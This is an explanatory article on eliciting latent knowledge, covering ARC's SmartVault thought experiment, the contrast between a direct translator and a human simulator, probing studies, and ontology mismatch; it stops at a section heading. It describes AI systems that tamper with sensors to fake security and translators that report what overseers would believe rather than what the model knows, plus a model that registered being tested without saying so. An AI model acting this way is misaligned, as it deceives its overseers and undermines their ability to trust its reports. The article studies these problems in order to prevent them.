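# Translating a predictor's internal knowledge into answers to human questions

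## What a predictor knows and its observers cannot see

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it represents internally but that its ordinary output leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems acting as people intend, introduced the name in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that forecasts camera footage well enough to forecast faked footage too, and asked how its users could train it to tell them when footage was faked. Later work includes theoretical searches for a training procedure that guarantees honest answers, and experiments that train one network to describe what goes on inside another.

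"Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A fact can also stay latent when the asker has all the data. In the paper's other example, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to an operator. The readings mean nothing to the operator, but the drone may infer from them the shape and distance of every object nearby.

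### Predictors, activations and probes

A predictor is a model that learns to forecast data, such as the next frame of a video or the next word of a text. During training, a number called the loss measures how far each forecast missed. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. Nobody specifies what the model should represent between input and forecast, so its makers may not know what it represents.

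The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain because they carry the content of the computation but people cannot easily decode them. A second network can take them as input. The simplest such reader is a probe, a small classifier that recovers one property from activations. A researcher runs the predictor on many inputs whose correct answers are known, records the activations, trains the probe on most of the activations and tests it on the rest. A translator is a more ambitious reader that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer.

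The best-known demonstration uses the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The model never received the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for the same network before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained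 network stayed above 25%.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped from white to black. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), corrected one of the findings by showing that linear probes do work if they are trained to separate the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained to find disc colours, while the network represents the board linearly in terms of current player and opponent.

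### The SmartVault

In ARC's thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera would record next. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches for an action sequence whose predicted footage this model rates highly.

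Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, which is why the system is used. Some of them keep the diamond safe. Others lose it and put a replica on the pedestal, or feed the camera a picture of a diamond. The ratings depend only on the footage, so they don't steer the planner toward sequences that keep the diamond safe. The system could therefore choose one that loses the diamond without any intent to deceive. ARC's later note *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the goal as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will actually remain from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to remain.

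More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently capable planner might defeat any fixed set of sensors, and partly because they disliked the idea of owners in an arms race with their own security systems. They proposed questioning the predictor instead. If the evaluators could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how it fooled the sensors.

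The proposal assumes that the predictor knows something the camera doesn't show. Suppose a plan lets a thief carry off the diamond while the camera plays an old recording. A predictor that modelled only the room would forecast footage of an empty pedestal, and its loss would be high. To forecast the diamond on screen, the predictor must compute differently depending on whether the camera still shows the room, and a translator would read that difference. ARC works through the case of a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. If such a predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because of tampering, the tampering must appear somewhere in the probabilities it computes.

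Real networks can take shortcuts, so accurate forecasts do not show that a model has found the explanation a scientist would give. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict trajectories accurately, even in solar systems new to it. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. The forces it predicted after that implied a law that did not resemble Newton's and that differed between slices of the data. The network had evidently learned to extend orbits without using Newtonian force. This weakens the general inference from prediction to knowledge, but less so in the SmartVault, where the forecast itself depends on whether somebody has tampered with the camera. Even there the inference needs varied training data, because a predictor trained on only one kind of tampering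 could simply have associated one pattern of actions with one kind of footage.

### The task, stated formally

Christiano and colleagues start from an ordinary training run, which they call the unaligned benchmark: an architecture M with weights θ, a loss ℒ, and an optimisation algorithm that finds weights with a low loss. To solve ELK for that run, someone must supply a modified architecture M⁺ and a training procedure for it that uses a similar amount of computation. M⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M, and after producing all its other outputs it can answer a question Q in natural language. Once trained, it must satisfy three conditions:

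1. It runs in similar time to the original model.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss on the original task is similar to the original model's.
3. When somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than some other answer A′.

The first two conditions keep the solution competitive. If honesty made the predictor much slower or much less accurate, developers would be under pressure to use the version that cannot answer questions.

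The third condition does not require truth. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world, that is, if Pr(Y = y | what it observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what it observes) for every alternative ŷ. A predictor that a thief has fooled can therefore be honest but wrong. This definition assumes that the system and its questioners divide the world into the same variables. ARC does not assume this, and in its announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, it described the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

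### When a model counts as knowing

Everything in the third condition hangs on the word "know", for which ARC has no formal definition. It offers a set of informal criteria instead. When a model answers A and all of the following hold, ARC takes that as compelling evidence that the model knew A′ was better:

- Q is unambiguously about something out in the world, call it Z, both on this input and in the relevant training examples.
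- A and A′ are very different answers. If they are numbers, the gap is large compared with the uncertainty.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model has a full grasp of how people use the relevant words, and it would answer Q correctly wherever a person could work out Z, if that lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the loss: the best output would have been different had Z been different.
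- Some feature of the model's computation robustly tracks Z, and the model reaches a lower loss because it does.
- On this particular input, the output scores much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in a counterfactual world where A was the better answer, and the same feature is the reason.

The stolen diamond and the looped recording are a clear case. Someone asks whether the camera is showing what is happening in the room, and the system answers "yes". The question is concrete, and its two possible answers are clearly different. People know what a disconnected camera does, and ARC's scenario assumes a model that can predict how they talk about it. The state of the camera also determines what the footage will contain. A live camera would have shown an empty pedestal, so the model's forecast of a diamond succeeded because something inside the model registered the switch.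 A perfect replica on the pedestal fits the last criterion a little less well, because the footage would look the same with either stone there.

V-JEPA 2, a real video model, is a borderline case. Its encoder turns video into activations, and its predictor fills in the activations for regions that the experimenters have hidden. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested the model on rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball and later opens, and checked whether the predictor's filled-in activations looked more like a box with a ball in it or an empty one. The question "Is the ball still in the box?" has a definite referent and two opposite answers. The model has no language, so a translator would have to supply its own. A linear probe on the encoder's activations identified the contents of the closed box with a score between 0.91 and 1.00 for the three and a half seconds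 after it closed, which looks like a feature that tracks Z. But the same probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

By the last criterion, this model does not know about the ball, since its output would have scored better if the ball had vanished. But a faint trace of the ball survived in the output. Training the predictor alone for 3,000 more steps on synthetic scenes with boxes raised the share of scenes in which it kept the ball from 5% to 100%. The encoder had been supplying the information, and the released predictor had barely used it. Whether a translator that answers "the box is empty" has hidden something depends on whether "the model" means the encoder or the whole system, and ARC's criteria leave that open. For now, ARC accepts such disputes and leaves the verdict to human judgment. It argues that the proposals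 so far fail on cases where the verdict is obvious.

### Two neighbouring tasks

When a chatbot is asked what it thinks, its reply is another output shaped by training on what people write and approve of, and it can leave out things that the activations contain. Anthropic trained a copy of its model Claude to describe another copy's activations in words. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that it registered the situation as a test, although its written text never mentioned this. Anthropic warns that such descriptions sometimes invent details, so the figure is tentative evidence rather than a measurement. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a proposal for an honest predictor, tries to separate questions about whether something is the case from questions about what a person would say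 by giving each its own form. The proposal still describes eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as "not fully resolved".

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, is closer to ELK. If a single neuron represented the diamond's presence, researchers could find and read it, and the SmartVault's owner would need nothing more. Christiano and colleagues worry about the opposite extreme, where a familiar human concept corresponds to such a complicated function of the activations that the function takes longer to describe than the predictor itself. Interpreters could then "find" almost any structure they were looking for. They would need rules for choosing between rival interpretations, which brings them back to ELK. The owner also wants an answer about the diamond and doesn't need an account of the circuitry. ARC has since moved towards explanation. In *Returning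 to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how trained networks behave and use them to predict where that behaviour will change. He gives the plan roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

### The builder and the breaker

In 2021 ARC judged proposals on paper, using a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker replies with a test case, which specifies how the predictor might work inside and how the people who label the training data might reason. The builder says which translator the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that the same training could produce instead. If the builder objects that the scenario is implausible or inconsistent, the breaker must add more detail. If the scenario remains plausible and consistent, the strategy fails and the builder must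 find another.

ARC rejects a strategy if it finds a single counterexample, however unlikely. It allows counterexamples in which the predictor does tidy inference in a Bayes net, despite the objection that no real network does this, because one could, at least in part, and a strategy meant for any predictor must also work on this one. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they feared that methods tuned to current systems might break down soon after AI passed human ability, with little warning and little time to find replacements. Testing on paper is also quick, since a researcher can defeat many strategies in the time it takes to implement one. However, a counterexample shows only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, and the strategy might still work on every network that anyone actually builds. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

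The builder's first proposal in the game, which most people would also try first, was to train the translator on situations simple enough for people to label with confidence, including some obvious tampering, and hope that it would then answer the hard questions honestly. The proposal failed because a translator that detects tampering from the predictor's internal state gets all of those examples right, but so does a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the same footage. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

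## Translating the predictor's state versus simulating a human's answer

Christiano described the human simulator in blog posts earlier in 2021, before ARC gave it that name. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagined training an AI both to make money for its owner and to answer questions about the world. If the AI bought a stock because it expected a merger, the owner would want it to mention the merger. The training answers would cover only questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano's "intended policy" is an AI that answers from its own picture of the world. His "instrumental policy" answers well only because good answers earn a low loss, and it could do this by, for example, predicting what a human would say.

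His post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gave formulas for the two kinds of answer, and ARC's report in December turned them into the direct translator and the human simulator. He also proposed a way to train for the intended policy. Evan Hubinger then worked on the proposal with him and wrote *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which describes many problems with it and fixes for some of them.

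### Two Bayes nets

To say exactly what each translator computes, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net specifies how its variables depend on one another, so anyone who learns the values of some variables can update the probabilities of the rest. This updating is called inference.

The predictor's net has variables for the early footage, the actions and the later footage. Its other variables might represent anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the early footage and the actions to their observed values, infers the rest, and outputs its probabilities for the later footage. The people who label the training data have a different net. They see the actions and the whole video, infer the values of their own variables, and answer using the ones the question is about.

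A direct translator converts the results of the predictor's inference into values for the variables in the human net. Suppose the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator finds the points occupied by the diamond, determines which of the human net's values describes that location, and uses that value to answer the question.

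A human simulator takes only the actions and footage from the predictor, including the footage the predictor forecasts, and runs inference in the human net to work out what a person who saw them would believe. It fills in the human variables with those beliefs, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what the person should believe.

In Christiano's notation, ω stands for the observations and s for a possible history of the world. P gives the human's probabilities for histories, and O(s) is what the human would observe if history s happened. A dash marks the predictor's version of each, and c converts the predictor's histories into human ones. For a question q:

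IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The function Answer takes a set of probabilities expressed in human terms and returns a reply. For the intended answer, those probabilities come from the predictor's inference, the result of which is converted into human terms at the end, while the human answer uses the human's inference and needs no conversion.

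ARC also wrote both translators as short programs for an artificial world, Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and infer objects from changes in those counts. For example, they recognise a "glider" when a difference of five moves across the blocks. The direct translator calculates the probability of a glider at a given place and time by adding up the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain the glider's pattern there. The human simulator converts each history into block counts, works out how strongly a person who saw those counts would believe in a glider, and averages over the histories. The honest answer is well defined in this world, even though the humans have no concept of a cell pattern.

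### A worked example

Suppose the SmartVault is considering a plan after which the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal. The predictor's net assigns 95% probability to someone stealing the diamond behind a fake feed and 5% to nobody touching it, with the same footage in both cases. A person reads through the actions, recognises nothing suspicious, and gives a fake feed 0.1% probability, as she would on any ordinary day.

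The direct translator converts each history into human terms and adds up the probabilities of those in which the diamond is there. This gives 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so it reports a 5% chance.

The human simulator applies Bayes' rule with the person's probabilities:

P(diamond there | footage) = (0.999 × 1) / (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1) = 0.999

The 1s are the probabilities of this footage under each history. Since they are equal, the footage gives the person no reason to change her mind, and the human simulator reports 99.9%, which accurately forecasts her opinion. This answer would be the same if the predictor's probability of theft had been 50% or 5%, because neither change would alter the actions or the footage.

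The two translators can also rank plans in opposite orders. Suppose an ordinary defence has a 90% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and if it fails, the camera clearly shows a thief taking the diamond.

| Plan | Predictor's probabilities | Direct translator: "diamond is there" | Human simulator: "diamond is there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake feed | 95% stolen unseen, 5% untouched | 5% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary defence | 10% stolen in plain view, 90% untouched | 90% | about 90% |

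A planner that picks the plan with the highest reported chance of safety chooses the ordinary defence if the reports come from the direct translator, and the fake feed if they come from the human simulator. Christiano warned of the second outcome in his post on mismatched world models. Corrupted sensors can show a level of security that no real defence could achieve, so a search for apparent security may lead to hacking the sensors.

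### Why a low loss does not show honesty

The argument against simple training is that it could produce a human simulator. People label the data by watching the video, reading the actions and drawing conclusions, and a human simulator does the same. Any finite set of labels also fits absurd rules, such as answering correctly unless the year is 2022 and then saying "banana", but ARC expects ordinary training methods to avoid those. A human simulator is a more serious concern because it follows one coherent rule that correctly describes how the labels were produced.

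The training set covers only tampering that people can recognise. ARC imagines ensuring this by having a weak AI run the vault. Suppose a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens but leaves a corner of the photograph visible. The direct translator reads the photograph's presence from the predictor's net, the human simulator predicts that a person would notice the corner, and both answer that the camera is not showing the room.

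If the two translators give the same answers on every training case, they have the same loss, so the loss cannot determine which one gradient descent finds. That would depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, which make some functions easier to reach than others. ARC's point is that nobody has shown that these factors favour the direct translator. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, described the choice more loosely, writing that the AI would decide "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin".

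The loss must be designed carefully for an honest translator even to match a human simulator's score. Several sentences can express the same correct answer, so a loss that rewards matching the labeller's wording favours a model of the labeller. It can also penalise an honest answer of 97% when the labeller was certain. ARC suggests comparing each answer with an alternative and giving it a loss of 1 if people judge it unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer then incurs no loss for its phrasing, as long as people never confidently prefer a worse answer.

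When people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator has the advantage. If they mislabel 10 of 10,000 cases, it can reproduce all 10 wrong labels, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly wherever it knows the label is wrong. Such mistakes happen in practice. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post about the naive strategy, mentioned a robot hand trained on human preferences that only looked as if it was grasping the right object.

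Some researchers consider errors in the human labels the main obstacle. ARC cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict the labels will always be to model the person who gives them. ARC thinks people could make errors rare enough, for example by having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, or by tracing which examples push the translator towards simulation and rechecking those. The acceptable error rate depends on how many examples the translator needs. With 10,000 examples, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do, while a billion examples would need a rate of around one in a billion. Even with perfect labels, translation and simulation would fit the data equally well, so ARC prefers to work on that problem first.

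Friedl and colleagues turned both halves of this argument into theorems. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the best possible score under every change in circumstances, and they replace the human with any evaluator that marks answers by its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, because an agent that answered honestly would lose marks. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't discriminate between robustly capable agents may still produce a simulator. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer who labels every training snippet correctly but would miss subtle bugs in snippets written to deceive. A model that learned to find bugs and one that learned to predict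 the engineer would earn the same score in training but disagree about the deceptive code.

The result for the perfect evaluator is weaker than the paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests. It shows that simulation may happen, but not how likely it is. It also covers only methods that are indifferent between agents with equally good behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that examines how an agent computes its answers. Still, it shows that good scores alone cannot establish that an agent is honest, even when every label is correct.

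Training a model on true labels doesn't always reward honesty. If the model doesn't know the answer, training on the true label rewards it for saying something it doesn't believe. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained language models to admit when an earlier answer of theirs was false, and measured whether the honesty carried over to questions about hidden objectives. One training set used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. The carry-over largely disappeared when the admissions were based on the true answers, and much of it, but not all, returned when they were based on what the model believed. This is only indirect evidence about a translator that reads another network's activations, because these models were describing their own earlier replies.

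### The case for optimism

Many machine-learning researchers expect training to find the direct translator. Christiano wrote that over seven years of conversations, a large share of the optimists he met expected to find some strategy that would get smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. On this view, the predictor has already computed what will happen to the diamond, and reading off the result should be easier than simulating a person who reasons about footage. ARC called this view plausible at first sight. Experiments that train readers on easy cases and test them on hard ones provide direct evidence about it.

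Christiano gave another reason to find direct translation natural. If two fake feeds differ only in that one has a visible glitch, a direct translator classes both as fake, but a human simulator classes the flawless one as real. A small change in the predictor's state therefore reverses the simulator's answer, so a training method that favoured smooth mappings might avoid simulation. Christiano liked the idea but could not make it work. The method would need a way to tell which of the predictor's internal states are close to each other, and he saw no reliable way to learn that without relying on the human simulator's own mapping.

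Christiano also saw reasons why simulation might be easier to learn. In his formulas, both kinds of answer require the predictor's model and the human's, but the intended answer also requires the conversion c, which could be very complicated. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them may already contain a model of human reasoning that the translator can reuse. ARC's argument doesn't depend on such reuse, because a translator could learn to model people from scratch. Christiano said he was not very confident in the simplicity argument and wanted to see it checked on specific examples. Whether several of the penalties meant to separate the two translators work depends on which translator is simpler.

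*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find truth-related directions in a model's activations without labels. These findings support the assumption that the predictor has knowledge to translate. But in the worked example, the human simulator is attached to a predictor that represents the theft well. Even better evidence of knowledge inside the predictor would not settle the disagreement, which is about which function of the predictor's state training will find.

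### Better labels

Correct labels for some cases that fool an observer would distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because only the direct translator would get those cases right. ARC considered three ways to obtain such labels and found a counterexample to each.

The simplest approach is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer happens to check for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A translator that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, which increases its loss.

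However, training could instead produce a better simulator. The operator's trick was new to the observer, but the observer would have understood an explanation of it, so it lies within the human net. A simulator that does more thorough inference in that net than any person could check for all hundred weaknesses and find number 9. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so ARC assumes only that the simulator does as well as it can. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have detected the weakness, and ARC argues that a simulator doing its best would then find it too. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. The operator's labels therefore contain no case that favours the direct translator.

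The improved simulator fails when a plan uses something no human knows. ARC's example is a fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking series of actions corrupt the camera's memory. A human operator might carry out that series by accident but would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching, so simulating the operator's answer would not reveal the attack.

One strategy is to expand what humans know. People could use AI assistants to form hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and then label plans with their improved understanding. A simulator limited to the human's original Bayes net would get the new cases wrong. ARC grants that the assistants would be honest, assuming the success of proposals such as debate and iterated amplification, which try to keep AI safe by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check.

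In ARC's counterexample, people may need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent found the predictor's net because it forecasts well, while people expand their own nets through steps they understand. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might need far more computation to train. A solution to ELK can use only a limited amount of computation, and people might reach that limit before they understood everything the predictor knows. The translator could then simulate the best-informed human possible within the limit.

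ARC has not shown that explanation always takes more resources. It concedes that someone might prove that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, which would defeat the counterexample.

Christiano also considered having AI helpers build new sensors so intricate that simulating what a person would conclude from all of them would be harder than translating the predictor's state directly. He doubted this would give more than a modest advantage, because a simulator might find a shortcut that ignored the details of the sensors. He also found it odd to build physical instruments to extract information the model already had.

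*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a more recent proposal, trains a language model on examples with a range of oversight quality, each marked with how good the oversight was. The model is then asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model already having some representation of what such an evaluator would want and being able to use its latent knowledge to supply it. A version of ARC's counterexample applies here too, because the model could learn to simulate an evaluator of whatever quality the marker specifies. Its "ideal" evaluator might then be an extremely careful person who still knows nothing about the transistors.

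### Imitative generalization

ARC's third attempt, imitative generalization, would use gradient descent to search for the knowledge that people should adopt. Beth Barnes set out the reasoning in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. To judge a model's plans, overseers need everything it knows, but they can only train it on questions that they can already answer. *Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts that Christiano had attributed part of the trouble to neural networks using the "wrong universal prior", meaning that the assumptions they bring to data don't match what people find plausible. Imitative generalization tries to replace that prior with human judgment.

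It starts from the set of possible changes to the human net. One change, z, might be the belief that reading one part of a computer's memory over and over can corrupt the parts next to it. A network learns to predict how a person, with AI assistance, would forecast the footage after accepting z. A search then looks for the change with the highest score. In symbols, with xᵢ for the early footage and actions in example i and yᵢ for the later footage:

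score(z) = log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the change to begin with. The sum measures how well they would forecast the footage if they accepted it. A change scores well if it explains a lot of footage without seeming too far-fetched. People would then adopt the highest-scoring change, use it to operate the vault, and label the results.

If this worked, the labels would be based on the best net that the available computation could find, instead of the best one people could reach through science with the same amount of computation. A person who accepted the belief about computer memory could recognise the attack in the action sequence and label it as tampering, while the simulator that beat the previous strategy would miss it.

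ARC objects that the change that predicts best might not preserve any of people's old concepts. People need the new net to keep "diamond" and "robber" while adding facts about transistors, but the score rewards only forecasts of footage and initial plausibility. The winning net might have no variable for the diamond, or it might keep a variable labelled "diamond" and use it for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could use either net to forecast what the camera will show, but they would not know how to label anything beyond the footage.

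People might still be able to work out what the net means. ARC imagines that aliens simulating our universe give us the simulation's code, a computer fast enough to run it, and a program that turns the result into video. Discovering the rules in that code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. By running the code, we might find within a few years which parts of it correspond to people and furniture, and the right correspondence might seem obvious once we had it.

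ARC did not want to rely on that. It wanted a procedure that would let people recognise the right correspondence for any net, even if they never had time to carry the procedure out. Without one, they could label the cases they understood and train a translator on those, but the result might again be a human simulator. ARC concluded that better data would not be enough, and that training would also need something to favour the direct translator over the human simulator when both fit the labels equally well.

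## What makes a translation correct when the predictor's concepts differ from ours

Christiano's formula for the intended answer contains a function c, which converts the predictor's histories of the world into human ones. If the predictor tracks the things we do, such as diamonds, cameras and thieves, c does little more than match the predictor's terms to ours. If it tracks something else, we need to explain what makes one choice of c right and another wrong.

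A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between the predictor's ontology and ours. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor reasons in a probabilistic model, such as a Bayes net, that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. In 2021 they could not say whether this case was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem. They thought the rest would come mainly from predictors that learn or plan while making a forecast.

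The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a correct translation only informally. The predictor's model and the human model both predict well, so each presumably corresponds to reality somehow, and a correct translation would go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human model. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that such a mapping exists, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify it precisely, or even explain why we should expect it to exist. We also cannot check a translation against reality directly. *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) points out that when Alice judges Bob's beliefs to be true, she has only found that they match her own.

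### Finer, coarser and messy mismatches

Some predictors would need hardly any translation. ARC's note on mechanistic anomaly detection describes a hypothetical, very simple predictor that has a diamond among its basic objects and models the diamond's properties as constant.

A predictor with finer concepts than ours might track atoms where people think of solid objects and fluids. "The diamond is on the pedestal" would then correspond to an enormous set of atomic arrangements, and the translator would have to test whether the current arrangement is in that set. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful for illustration but don't expect real mismatches to look like it. They also think this kind of mismatch would be one of the easier ones to handle, because scientists could trace how the new structures make up the familiar ones.

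A predictor with coarser concepts than ours lacks variables that people care about. It might make long-term forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that never mention any individual's beliefs or preferences. It would then not separately represent what a particular person wants, though its principles may still imply an answer. Such a predictor should also be good at forecasting what individuals say, so a translator could easily learn to report what people would say they want instead of what they actually want.

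Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables may not be recognisable as concepts. The predictor might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from many tangled correlations. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognise some internal structures but not others. These models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, or some of their thinking may have no short explanation.

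### Gliders in a world of cells

In ARC's Game of Life example, the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only how many cells are alive in each block. The predictor's concepts are finer than ours, and the correct mapping between the two is known. The predictor's model includes the rules of the game. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

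The people explain the counts with a theory of objects. One kind, which they call D, has size 5, moves diagonally, and sometimes shoots out of regions they call "Active", their catch-all term for confusing activity. They know that a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34. They don't know that it consists of these five cells:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

This pattern is a glider. In empty space it takes on other shapes for three steps, and at the fourth it reappears one cell to the right and one cell down.

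The direct translator needs a table that gives the cell pattern for each of the people's objects, so that it can find those objects in the predictor's histories. The entry for D is the glider, which is correct because a glider does what the people believe a D does. It contributes five live cells to the count and moves diagonally at the right speed.

A rival mapping can fit the same labelled answers without simulating anybody. Suppose that in every labelled case the gliders travel through empty space, and none appears or crashes within 40 steps of the moment being labelled. A glider is then at a given place exactly when there is a glider ten cells further along the diagonal 40 steps later. A translator could interpret "there is a D here now" as referring to that later glider and still get every label right. In a new case where a clump of live cells blocks the path, the correct mapping would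 still report a glider, but the rival would report none because the glider never arrives. Both translators read the predictor's cells, so confirming that a translator uses the predictor's internal state would not rule out the rival.

### Cheap truth

The rival glider mapping is one of a great many. According to the "cheap truth" objection, we can nearly always find an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the teacher's answers true, whether or not the teacher is right. Training that rewards only agreement with the teacher does not favor the interpretation we want over the others.

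The objection draws on mathematical logic, where an interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The objects can be anything, as long as there are enough of them, so they could be parts of a network's state. Suppose a teacher falsely claims that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the camera is working. The two claims don't contradict each other, so some assignment of "diamond", "pedestal" and "camera" to parts of the predictor's state makes both true.

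Probes have a similar freedom. A linear probe that reads d activations and has an adjustable threshold can reproduce any pattern of yes and no on d + 1 examples, unless the examples all lie in one hyperplane. With 4,096 activations, it can fit 4,097 answers chosen by coin flips. Testing the probe on new examples exposes this, because the activations don't predict new coin flips. But a teacher's mistakes can follow a pattern. A translator could learn the pattern, predict the teacher's answer on new examples, and choose an interpretation of the predictor's state under which that answer is true. It would give the same answers as a human simulator, even though each answer came with a supposed translation of the predictor's state.

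W. V. Quine raised this problem for human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at any one of these means pointing at all of them. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

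Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, from the late 1970s, concerns truth instead of behaviour. Given an interpretation that makes a theory true, we can swap the objects around and change what every predicate applies to so that it matches the swap. "The diamond" might now refer to the camera, and "is on the pedestal" to a set that contains the camera. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so the truth of the whole theory cannot settle what its words refer to. Putnam argued that it doesn't help to add that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, because that is just another sentence to reinterpret. His critics answered that causes can fix what a word refers to whether or not the theory contains a sentence about them.

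The SmartVault's owner doesn't have to settle that dispute, because a translator that applied Putnam's swap consistently would answer every question the same way as the intended translator. The harmful interpretations, like the rival glider mapping, agree with the intended one on the labelled questions but differ on others. To exclude them, we need some constraint beyond agreement with the labels.

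### Information and use

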